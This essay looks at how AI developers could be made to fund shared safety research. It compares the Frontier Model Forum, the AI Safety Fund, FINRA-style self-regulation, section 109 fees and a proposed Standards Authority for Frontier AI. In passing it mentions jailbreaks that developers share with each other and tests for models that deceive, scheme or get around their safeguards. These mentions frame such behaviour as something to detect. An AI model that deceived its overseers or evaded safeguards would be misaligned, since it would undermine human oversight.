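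The Forum also pays for some research directly. With Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, it funded a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In the trial, 153 people had eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, at 69% against 55%, but this difference fell just short of significance.

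So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect, and today's models are much stronger than those of mid-2025. Even so, the trial produced expensive evidence that no single developer had much reason to fund for everyone else, and any developer can now read the results.

Until 2025 an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the AI Safety Fund. The *AISF Biosecurity RFP*, a call for proposals for projects of up to $600,000 and one year, said that the fund was independent of its funders and that criticising them would not count against a proposal. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over. Representatives of the member companies sit on the Forum's board, so the companies now oversee the body that pays outsiders to find faults in their products. The second round of grants gives no obvious sign that this has made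 the fund less willing to fund critical research. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a grant to Apollo Research for monitors that try to catch AI agents scheming, but the fund had asked for those proposals while Meridian was still in charge.

### Small pools and larger budgets

The $12 million the fund has raised since 2023 is a tiny sum for companies of this size. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) puts top AI companies' annual capital spending, which includes data centres and chips, at between $19 billion and $100 billion each. At the bottom of that range, $12 million is about 0.06% of one company's capital spending in a year.

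The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, runs the Alignment Project, a larger pool than the AI Safety Fund. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend and remain under human control. The project began in July 2025 with £15 million and had £27 million by the following February, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The 60 projects it chose from more than 800 applications include one by economists who study how to design rules and incentives for AI systems.

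OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division also contributed, as did charities and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. Google and Meta are not among the listed backers. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company has no influence over which projects receive the money. Evidently, a company can be willing to fund research it doesn't control, at least when it has chosen the amount and trusts the body in charge.

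Voluntary funding can be hard to plan around, though. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute expected to take applications for another round that summer. Later that year, it announced on its page *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. The Institute gave no reason, so this is not evidence that the contributors lost interest, but a research group that had hoped to apply would have had to look for funding elsewhere.

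Philanthropy also contributes a good deal. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, runs on a $36 million grant, three times what the AI Safety Fund has raised from all its backers. In October 2026, Anthropic pledged a potentially much larger sum, a 5% stake, to a "public benefit fund". But The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) mentions the labour market as one possible focus, and it is too early to count any of the money as safety funding.

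Most of what developers spend on safety probably stays inside their own companies. OpenAI says it invests heavily in its own safety work but gives no figure. The best available figure still comes from Gan's report that Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing for safety in one week. If a company spent $1 billion a year on research computing, that share would be worth $60 million, or five times the size of the AI Safety Fund. The small size of the pools therefore shows that developers put very little of their money where a rival has as much say over it as they do, not that they neglect safety.

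They have some good reasons for this besides selfishness. OpenAI points out that some alignment research requires the newest models and a lot of computing power, which outsiders seldom have. It thinks outside researchers are better placed to explore theoretical ideas and approaches that don't fit a company's plans. On this view, a pool should mainly pay for research that companies would not do well themselves, and it could be fairly cheap.

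### Threat information for members only

In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share three kinds of information with one another: weaknesses in their models, threats from people trying to attack or steal them, and signs that a model has a dangerous new ability. They have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* limits this exchange to member companies, so the information is a club good, unlike the work the Forum gives away.

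A member can use what it learns only for safety and security. For example, it could train its model to resist a jailbreak a rival has found, but it could not use the rival's information to build a better product. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) credits the first year of sharing with real improvements at member companies, though it offers no examples that an outsider could check.

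Access to threat information gives a developer a private reason to pay the Forum's dues, as insurance did for members of some unions. Keeping this information secret is easier to justify than keeping most research secret, because publishing a working jailbreak would also help people who want to misuse the model. But the secrecy hurts the customers of developers outside the Forum, whose models may have the same weakness.

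The Frontier Model Forum seems to recognise this problem. In its *Progress Update*, it announced plans to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. That would make more models safer, but it would also remove one reason to join.

Members also contribute information, which matters more than their money. The exchange works only if companies are candid about their own weaknesses, but a member could learn a great deal from the others while revealing little. The Forum warns that sharing quickly loses value when companies fear it will put them at a competitive disadvantage or expose them to penalties. A law could make a developer pay for research much more easily than it could make the developer tell its rivals about an embarrassing discovery.

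### A common fund for independent tests

Koivula and Tlaie, who work on AI risk at the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, want developers to pool much more. They propose an AI Assessment Fund that would hire outside organisations to test companies' models. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spent $19 billion would owe $9.5 million, and one that spent $100 billion would owe $50 million. A single company at the bottom of that range would pay nearly as much in a year as the AI Safety Fund has raised in total.

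The proposal is meant to keep assessors independent of developers, which is a different problem from free riding. A test of one company's model is mostly about that model, so the company could pay for it, as it pays its accountants. But Koivula and Tlaie worry that an assessor who depends on a developer for work will go easy on it. They cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and overlooked its fraud. Under their plan, the fund would select and pay the assessors and move them to another company after a set period. An independent non-profit would run the fund, partly to avoid trouble with competition law.

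Koivula and Tlaie also take encouragement from the German inspection bodies known as TÜV. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, without waiting for the state to make them. But each of them got his own boiler inspected and insured in return, which makes the comparison less encouraging than it looks. The AI Assessment Fund would offer its contributors credible tests. A careful developer might welcome these, but a careless one would probably prefer to keep its money and hire a friendlier assessor, and the proposal does not explain how anyone would stop it. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will eventually offer lower premiums to companies that undergo credible tests, and that stronger liability laws will make those discounts worth having.

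A charge based on capital spending would also be much harder to calculate than the $1-a-month dues at Ford. A company may use the same data centre to train its models and to rent computing power to customers, so someone would have to decide how much of the cost counts as AI development. And a developer that rents all its computing power could owe far less than one that owns its data centres, even if they train equally powerful models.

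### A pool or a duty to spend

The most ambitious spending target would not require a pool. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers first called for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use in October 2023. Insurance Journal's *Governments and Firms Should Spend More on AI Safety, Say Top Researchers* reports that they addressed governments as well as companies. They also wanted companies to be liable for reasonably foreseeable and preventable harms from frontier systems.

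Suppose a developer has $20 billion in AI capital spending and a $3 billion research budget. It would owe the AI Assessment Fund $10 million. Under a one-third rule, it would have to devote $1 billion to safety and ethical use, a hundred times as much, but it could spend all of that in-house, on its own models.

Requiring each company to spend money on safety in-house would remove some of the advantage of neglecting it, since no company could undercut its rivals by spending nothing. It would also keep the work close to the newest models. But it would not by itself produce anything that other developers could use. If each Ford worker had been required to spend a dollar a month on their own working conditions, the total would have matched the union's dues, but the union would have had no money.

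Companies could also easily satisfy the rule by relabeling work they had already planned, because much research makes a model both safer and more capable. Money paid into a common fund is much easier to count, although the fund can waste it. A requirement to publish safety research would help others benefit from in-house spending, but each company would still choose the topics and would have little reason to choose those most useful to its competitors.

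One compromise would be to follow the plan for American energy suppliers to fund basic research at a non-profit institute of their choice. A government could set the amount each AI developer had to spend outside the company and let the developer choose among approved recipients, such as the Alignment Project or a university laboratory. As long as the recipients published their work, every developer would pay for research its rivals could use, and none could save money by leaving the funding to others.

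## A standards body for AI: compulsory membership or a fee alone

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that would set common safety standards for frontier developers. They are modeling it on the regulator of American stockbrokers, which almost every brokerage firm has to join. American finance also has a scheme much closer to the Rand formula, in which listed companies must pay for the body that oversees audits and the one that writes accounting rules, but don't join either.

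### Brokers have to join

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that writes rules for brokers, inspects their firms and punishes violations. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe it as an industry-funded body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades investments for the public to join. A firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop trading, so the arrangement resembles the union shop that Rand refused to impose at Ford.

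FINRA charges each firm mainly according to its revenue, its number of registered staff and the volume of shares it sells. FINRA sets the rates itself and files them with the SEC. A new fee can take effect as soon as FINRA files it, but the SEC can suspend it within 60 days and then reject it. The law requires the fees to be reasonable and fairly divided. If a firm doesn't pay, FINRA can give it 21 days' notice and then suspend it or cancel its membership. Members elect some of FINRA's governors, with separate seats for small, medium and large firms, but governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from within it.

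Rand feared that a vindictive union official could take away a worker's livelihood. Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, raised a similar worry about FINRA, which had accused it of repeatedly violating a disciplinary order. FINRA tried to expel the firm through a fast-track procedure that would have put the expulsion into effect before the SEC could review it. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit ruled that this was probably unconstitutional, because a private body would be shutting down a business without the government's agreement. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

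The ruling was preliminary and narrower than FINRA's opponents had hoped. FINRA can still expel a firm once the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. The judges did not settle whether the rest of FINRA's disciplinary system is constitutional.

A private body can also help run a compulsory charge if officials keep the final say. American telephone companies pay into a federal fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private non-profit estimates how much money the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the estimate to set the rate. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement 6–3, partly because the non-profit only advised the commission. An AI standards body could probably propose a fee in the same way if Congress authorised the fee and a federal agency approved the amount.

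### Listed companies pay without joining

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and other large companies. Under Section 109, listed companies pay for two private bodies. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects and disciplines auditors, and the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the accounting rules that companies follow.

Each body bases its fee on its budget for the year. The SEC must approve the audit board's budget and fee, and it reviews the accounting board's fee annually. Companies share each fee in proportion to their market value. If a fee is $350 million, a company with 1% of the combined value of all the companies charged owes $3.5 million. Companies worth less than $75 million pay nothing. Brokers have also helped fund the audit board since 2010.

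Refusing to pay breaches federal securities law. A simpler means of enforcement is that auditors are not allowed to give a clean opinion on the accounts of a company whose fee is overdue, and a listed company can hardly do without one. Under Hassabis's proposal for AI, discussed below, a standards body might similarly refuse to review a model until its developer had paid, though this would only work once review was compulsory.

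Section 109 fixed a weakness in the earlier system, in which auditors paid for their own oversight. In 2000, the division of the accountants' professional institute that funded the main oversight board refused to pay for special reviews of whether large audit firms were independent of their clients. Congress moved the cost to the audited companies, so auditors could no longer stop an investigation by withholding money. The equivalent for AI would be to have the businesses that use the models, rather than the developers, pay for testing them.

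Under the Rand formula, a worker at Ford could join the union and vote on how it spent the dues. A listed company that pays the Section 109 fee can't join the audit board, whose members the SEC appoints, so its position is much like a taxpayer's. Congress also decides whether the scheme continues. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the audit board and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate removed that part.

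Market value is a sensible basis for this fee because shareholders ultimately bear the cost, and those with more money invested have more to lose from false accounts. It would suit AI developers less well. Suppose a $100 million research fee fell on five developers in proportion to the value of the companies that own them:

| Value of the company | Share of the total | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| $4 trillion | 66.7% | $66.7m |
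| $1 trillion | 16.7% | $16.7m |
| $900 billion | 15.0% | $15.0m |
| $80 billion | 1.3% | $1.3m |
| $20 billion | 0.3% | $0.3m |

If each developer gained $40 million from the research, as in the earlier example, the largest would lose about $27 million and the other four would all gain more than they paid. In reality, the largest company might well gain more than the others, because it has more customers and more to lose from an accident. But a company like Google owes much of its value to advertising and other businesses that existed long before its current AI models. Revenue from AI would be a fairer basis for the fee, although a company that sells AI as part of other products could dispute how much of its revenue to count.

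### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, brought FINRA into the debate by publishing *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He calls for the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI, which could be a partnership between government and industry or a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA. The federal government would oversee it in either case. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who release models for others to download and modify.

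Most of the money would probably come from industry. Hassabis expects the sum to be substantial, since the body would need to hire first-rate specialists and pay for the computing power to test large models. He doesn't say how companies would divide the bill or whether they would all have to pay. Those two questions matter most for a comparison with Rand, and FINRA and section 109 differ greatly on both.

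The body would first choose a set of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and the score on each that makes a model "frontier". Any organisation whose model reached those scores would become a "Frontier Lab" and would give the body access to its new models for review up to 30 days before release. Reviewers would look for dangerous abilities, for instance in hacking or biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.

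Developers would help design the first tests. Over time the body would write its own and keep them secret, so developers couldn't train models to pass them. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests that involve national security.

Review would be voluntary at first. Hassabis wants it to become compulsory once the tests have proved effective and robust, and developers would then have to pass them before releasing a frontier model in the United States. He sets no date and doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough. If the developers had to agree, any of them could delay the requirement by disputing the tests.

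Compulsory review would partly solve the problem that undermined the gas surcharge, which was that companies that paid it lost customers to companies that didn't. Hassabis would apply the rules to frontier models from any country, including freely downloadable ones, so a foreign developer couldn't undercut American rivals in their own market by skipping the tests. But it would be hard to stop people in the United States from downloading a model released abroad.

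The plan does not require developers to join the body. Congress could make every frontier developer submit to review and pay for it, while making membership optional or creating a body with no members. That would be closer to section 109 than to FINRA, the model Hassabis chose. The difference would matter to a developer that objected to the body's policy views, because it could obey the safety rules without lending its name to the organisation behind them.

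### A federal agency instead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a federal agency. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* compares his plan with those of Hassabis and Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, all published within five weeks. The three agree that outsiders should test frontier models before release and that a single body should set the standards and certify that developers meet them. They disagree about how much power the government should have.

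A government agency would have no members, so it would avoid the question of compulsory membership, but it could still charge the industry fees. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, collects more than $4 million from a company that applies for approval of a new drug with data from clinical trials, as well as annual fees for drugs already on the market. Congress renews the system every five years, after the agency and the industry negotiate the fees and how quickly the agency will review applications. Critics worry that this makes the agency too eager to please the companies it regulates, but the fees have provided fairly reliable funding for drug reviews since 1992.

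The main advantage of an agency is that public officials would make the rules and could enforce them from the start, but its main disadvantage is that they might not want to. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems, and that they need independent standards and audits more than a regulator controlled by the White House. This concern is reasonable in the United States at present because President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", as The Straits Times (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, and an agency under his control might do very little.

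A compulsory fee would not fully protect a private standards body from politics. The SEC can cut the budget of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and a government that disliked an AI standards body could cut its fee in the same way. Funding the body entirely through voluntary contributions would avoid this risk but make it depend on the companies it was supposed to check.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

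Anthropic has nevertheless joined Google and OpenAI in planning a private body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that their talks began before 12 September 2026, when Amodei publicly called for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later and said the idea came from Hassabis's proposal.

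The companies originally wanted the federal oversight that Hassabis had described, and the White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) attributes the failure to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved.

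The result is a plan for a self-regulator without government oversight, which the companies provisionally call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As 李 describes it, the Standards Authority would have four main tasks:

- Support tests of new models by outside organisations before release.
- Write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- Spell out what developers must do to keep the safety promises they have already made voluntarily.
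- Set qualifications for independent auditors.

The companies have not decided whether the Standards Authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this work. Some members of the group planning the Standards Authority think the centre has too few resources to keep up with increasingly complex models and want to add more tests. Others will have to be convinced that a second body wouldn't duplicate the centre's work.

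Membership is also undecided. The planners don't expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of assessments, although these companies could come under the standards later if their models reached the frontier thresholds. It is hard to see how the Standards Authority would make an unwilling company comply. Stan notes that its enforcement powers remain unspecified, and no law would require companies to join it the way brokers must join FINRA.

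The founders might use commercial pressure instead. For example, Google, which rents computing power to other developers, could agree with its partners to refuse service to any developer that ignored the standards. In a comparable case, *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to a nonmember dealer in Texas without giving him a hearing or a reason. The Supreme Court held that this violated competition law. Courts have been more lenient where the SEC actively supervises a financial self-regulator's conduct, but the Standards Authority would have no federal supervisor.

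For similar reasons, the Standards Authority would struggle to use the most dramatic power in Hassabis's proposal, which is to coordinate a slowdown in AI development if the risks became serious enough. An agreement between competitors to delay their products looks much like a cartel, even when their motives are good. Federal oversight would therefore have given the founders some legal protection as well as the ability to compel others.

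By late September the planners were discussing who might lead the Standards Authority. 李 names Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI policy, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office, among the possible candidates for senior positions. 李 adds that the planners had not formally approached everyone on their list. They hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, there were no reports of a launch.

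Some of the sceptics have meanwhile joined a separate agreement. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a voluntary four-point plan centred on independent audits and strong internal controls. Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

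The accord may make the Standards Authority more useful, since companies that have promised independent audits will need a way to tell good auditors from bad ones. It also makes compulsion less likely for now, because Meta and Nvidia can point to their existing promise when anyone proposes a body with the power to charge them or block their products.

### Standards, tests and research

Funding safety research is not among the Standards Authority's four reported tasks. Hassabis's proposal doesn't include a research fund either, though it would encourage frontier developers to spend enough on their own safety and security research. So neither plan, as it stands, would make every developer contribute to shared research, which a Rand formula for AI would have to do.

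Some of the work would still count as research. No one yet has a reliable test for whether a model is deceiving its users, and inventing one would be a scientific advance that every developer could use. Hassabis also wants the body to encourage outside auditors to develop new tests. But a test only finds a problem, so if a model failed, its developer would have to work out how to fix it, and other developers might never learn the solution.

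The free-rider argument is also weaker for routine testing than for research, because each developer could pay for the review of its own models. The case for a general fee is stronger for designing the tests and standards, which every developer can use once they exist. Many private companies, for example, follow the American accounting rules without paying the section 109 fee.

A standards body could add research later. It would already know which companies counted as frontier developers and would have reason to contact them regularly, so it could collect a research fee fairly cheaply. It would also see what problems recurred across companies' models, which would help it choose projects. But a body that funded a safety method might be reluctant to conclude that the method didn't work. Giving each job to a separate organisation with its own fee would avoid this conflict, and section 109 already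 funds the audit and accounting boards this way.

### Protecting incumbents

Critics fear that the largest developers will use a standards body to hold back their competitors. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepted that AI needs rules, but objected that a few companies would write them and decide who else could take part. According to 李, some people in the industry have the same worry about the Standards Authority and think open-source developers are especially likely to be shut out of writing the rules.

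Even rules written in good faith can favour large companies, because many compliance costs don't depend on a company's size. If a full set of audits cost $2 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it on audits, while one with $50 million would spend 4%. Open-source developers could also find it harder to meet Hassabis's proposal that developers work with the standards body to fix serious weaknesses discovered after release. Such fixes are practical for a model that runs on a company's own servers, but much harder when thousands of people have their own copies.

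Smaller companies have some experience of being left out. In August 2026, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to discuss how the government would review new frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that smaller developers resented an arrangement whose details they could not see. They can hardly prepare for a review if only their larger rivals know what it involves.

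A nearly opposite criticism is that the founders will make the rules too weak. ARI, an American policy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that developers should contribute their expertise, but that companies that might gain from lax oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them". It points out that developers have weakened some of their own safety commitments over the past year, and it wants mandatory standards that government ultimately sets.

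The two criticisms are compatible. The founders could choose requirements they already meet, such as publishing long safety documents, which would add almost no work for them but a good deal for a new competitor. They could also leave out requirements that would slow their own releases. The rules would then burden outsiders without making the most powerful models much safer.

Hassabis's plan has several answers to the charge that it would protect incumbents. Models below the frontier would be exempt, including most models from start-ups and universities. Any organisation could become a Frontier Lab by building a good enough model, and he expects the label to carry prestige. Independent experts and open-source representatives would sit on the board, so the largest companies would not make decisions alone.

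The exemption would work well for a small start-up, which would have no tests to pass and perhaps no fee to pay. It would be less helpful to a company like Cohere if that company were trying to catch up with the leaders, because the rules would start to apply just as it became a serious competitor. The standards body would also choose the benchmarks that define the frontier. If the founders controlled the body, they could set the threshold low enough to catch a rival, or leave it unchanged while ordinary models improved past it. Board seats for outsiders would help only if the outsiders had enough votes to stop this.

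A fee modelled on section 109 would answer the critics better in some ways. The largest companies would pay most of the cost, the smallest would pay nothing, and none would gain control of the board by paying. Gomez's company might have to contribute once it was large enough, but it would not have to join an organisation run by its rivals. The founders would give up a good deal, since they would pay most of the cost of a body whose members a federal agency had chosen. They would also need a law to create the fee, and Meta and Nvidia have already helped stop a much milder proposal.

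## Who benefits from safety research, and who could be charged

Any law that made AI developers pay for shared research would have to justify charging only them when the research also helps many other people. Rand held that the people who benefited at Ford should bear the cost, which was easy to apply because the union contract covered a known group of workers and Ford paid all their wages. Published safety research helps a much wider group, including foreign developers, companies that give their models away for download, the businesses and individuals who use AI, and people who never use it but could be hurt in an accident. The case for a compulsory fee is that nobody can withhold the benefit from those who don't pay, but that also means much of the benefit goes to people no fund could bill.

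At Ford, too, some of the benefit went to people who paid no dues. Windsor's shopkeepers presumably sold more when the car workers earned more, and nobody suggested that they should pay the union. This didn't weaken Rand's argument, because the workers still got good value for their dollar a month. The argument would be weakened only if the people who pay got back less than they put in.

### When the public gains most

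In the earlier example, five developers each paid $20 million into a research fund, and every dollar spent was worth $0.40 to each of them. Suppose each dollar is also worth $3 to the public, because it prevents accidents and crimes that would have hurt people outside the industry. The developers then receive $2 of the $5 total benefit, or 40%, and pay the whole cost. They might reasonably ask why the public pays nothing, but each developer still ends up $20 million ahead and has no more reason to oppose the fee than before.

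The fee is much harder to defend if each developer gains only $0.15 from a dollar of research. Each pays $20 million and gets back $15 million. The public still gains $300 million, so the research is worth almost four times what it costs, but all five developers would vote against it. Rand told the workers to take the burden along with the benefit, but these developers would be paying for research that mostly benefits other people.

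| Gain to each developer per $1 | Gain to all five | Gain to the public | Developers' share of the gain | Each developer's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | $2.00 | $3.00 | 40% | $20m |
| $0.20 | $1.00 | $3.00 | 25% | $0 |
| $0.15 | $0.75 | $3.00 | 20% | −$5m |

The real proportions are unknown and surely differ between kinds of research. Developers probably get the smallest share of the benefit from research that prevents the worst accidents, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a developer worth $20 billion caused $500 billion of damage, at least 96% of the loss would fall on other people. Its rivals might also lose, since governments could respond to the disaster by restricting all developers.

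Developers that gain from a fund would still choose to make it too small, just as a large developer paying alone would stop too soon. If the developers' combined share of the benefit stayed at 40%, they would stop spending when another dollar produced $2.50 in total benefit, of which they would receive $1. A levy whose rate depended on their votes would therefore leave a lot of worthwhile research undone.

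### Charging those who create the risk

A developer that loses money on the fee might still owe it because its models create the danger that makes the research necessary. Eyal and Arbel base their case for using the tax system on this idea in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, objecting that "while the rewards from powerful models are private, the harms are socialized". On this view, developers can fairly be charged even though the public receives a large share of the benefit, because the public is only getting back some of the safety that the developers put at risk.

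The two justifications can produce very different bills. Suppose one of the five developers accounts for half of the expected harm from their models. That developer owes $20 million if payment depends on benefit and all five gain equally, but $50 million if payment depends on risk. It can't object to the risk-based fee on the grounds that it gets back only $15 million, because that fee isn't payment for a service.

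A company that gives away a powerful model would also tend to pay more under a charge based on risk than under one based on benefit. The company earns little from the model, so safety research would protect little income, but the model could still do a lot of damage. Businesses that use AI cautiously would pay less under a charge based on risk, even though safer models might spare them many problems.

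The choice also affects who should control the money. Workers at Ford had a strong claim to choose their union because it was acting for them. If developers pay because they endanger other people, those people have the better claim to decide what the research is for. Similarly, we don't usually let a polluting factory choose which river to clean up. Developers would know a lot about which projects were likely to work, which is a reason to consult them but not to give them a veto.

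There is a case for charging developers, even though they could object, with some justification, that the criminals who misuse a model create the risk, not the company that built it. One good safeguard can prevent many crimes, and a levy would be hard to collect from criminals.

A more practical difficulty is that nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to base charges on it. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) is a statement of research priorities that more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed at a conference in April 2025. It describes most ways of measuring AI risk as imprecise and hard to repeat. Insurers' methods work best for harms with an obvious financial cost, and can miss harms that arise when several risks combine.

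A government could base the charge on a rough substitute, such as the computing power a developer uses for training or the number of people who use its models. However, a careful company would then pay as much as a reckless one of the same size, so the charge would raise money for research without giving either company a reason to behave better.

Risk is probably the better justification for charging developers for research on catastrophic accidents, since they may get back much less than they pay. For methods that developers use every day, Rand's argument is simpler because it doesn't require anyone to estimate the harm.

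### Research that companies can partly keep

The law requires unions to serve non-members, but developers have much more control over who gets their safety research. They can keep a finding in-house, although it may leak when employees change jobs. A company that does this has less need for a compulsory fee, since its rivals can't easily free-ride on findings it hasn't shared. But those rivals may spend money rediscovering the same things, or release models with a flaw that someone else already knows how to fix.

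Some research requires access to a private model, so it can't be done without the developer's cooperation. A levy could pay an outside laboratory's salaries, but it wouldn't by itself give the laboratory that access. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends arrangements in which outside testers can't see a model's parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and the developer can't see exactly which tests they run. Such arrangements are technically possible, but someone still has to build them and decide how much access each kind of test needs. A law that created a research levy would therefore probably have to require access as well as money.

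Developers will pay for other safety research themselves because it improves their products. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and developers use those judgments to train it. A shared fund for such work would often replace money that companies would have spent anyway, and it might speed up the development of more dangerous models.

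Tsoy's model of a developer that supplies several competing businesses shows why a company may be unable to collect the full value of a safer product. The developer decides how much safety training to do before it negotiates a fee with each business separately. It gains from safety only if the businesses agree to pay more for a safer AI model.

As an invented example, suppose $10 million of safety training would save each of five businesses $4 million, or $20 million in total. If the developer can recover only 40% of the savings through higher fees, it gets back $8 million and won't do the work. The businesses would keep the other $12 million, so they would willingly cover the $2 million shortfall if they could act together. But they negotiate separately, after the developer has decided what to spend. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem and suggests that government could subsidise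 the developer, partly by taxing the companies that benefit.

The developer in this model is in a similar position to the union at Ford, and the businesses that use its product are the free riders, so a levy on developers would charge the wrong companies. A small charge on business customers would be closer to what Rand did, although someone would have to make sure the developer spent the money on extra safety work.

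The businesses tend to spend more on their own safety training than is best for the industry's profits, because a safer product gives each an advantage over its competitors. They cut back as the developer does more, but total safety training doesn't fall. Stronger competition can reduce the total because it leaves the businesses with less profit to protect. Legal minimum standards raise the total, but very strict ones could drive the developer out of the market.

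These results are only a partial guide to shared research. The main version of the model has one developer, so it can't show how rival developers would treat research that helps them all. Its measure of social benefit also leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. If it counted that harm, the businesses' spending would look less excessive and the developer's shortfall would probably look larger.

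### What rivals can afford to share

The companies that would pay the levy should want foreign developers to copy some of the research, even though free riding by competitors might seem especially unfair. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had not paid for the research, but both countries were safer if neither could start a war by accident. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

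The *Singapore Consensus* calls such subjects "areas of mutual interest", and compares them with the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. In AI, its examples include:

- the level of risk at which a developer should take action;
- warnings that a new model could help criminals around the world;
- records of serious accidents;
- evidence about which ways of managing risk work and which fail.

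Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and leading Chinese institutions took part in the conference, so the idea has some support among rivals. Their employers might not act on it, however, because the researchers contributed as individuals.

Bucknall and colleagues compare four kinds of research by asking whether cooperation would make AI more capable in general, help one rival more than another, reveal secrets or give someone a chance to do damage. They think research on verification, or ways to check claims about an AI system, is one of the less risky kinds. For example, two countries could develop a way to confirm how much computing power a company used to train a model. They think the same of research on common procedures, such as rules for reporting accidents. Sharing computing facilities is riskier because a partner could misuse them, and joint tests for biological or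 nuclear dangers could reveal sensitive information.

Even verification can be dangerous, because a country could secretly build a flaw into a jointly developed method and use it to cheat later. Developing the method in public and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw would make this harder.

These comparisons cover the risks of sharing research, not its value, so the safest subjects to share may not be the best ones for a levy to fund. Rules for reporting accidents may cost very little to write. Tests for dangerous biological abilities could cost much more, but a fund might have to keep the details from foreign developers and perhaps from some of its own contributors. Under Rand's argument, a company has a weaker obligation to pay for research it isn't allowed to see, unless it still benefits from the safer models that result.

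### Paying to rely on someone else's tests

A government could make each developer pay when it relies on research that another has funded, instead of charging every developer in advance. The United States already does this with pesticides. A company can't sell a pesticide there until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it, which usually requires a lot of expensive safety testing. A company that wants to sell a similar product later can do its own tests or cite the earlier ones, and the U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides* sets out when it has to pay for citing them.

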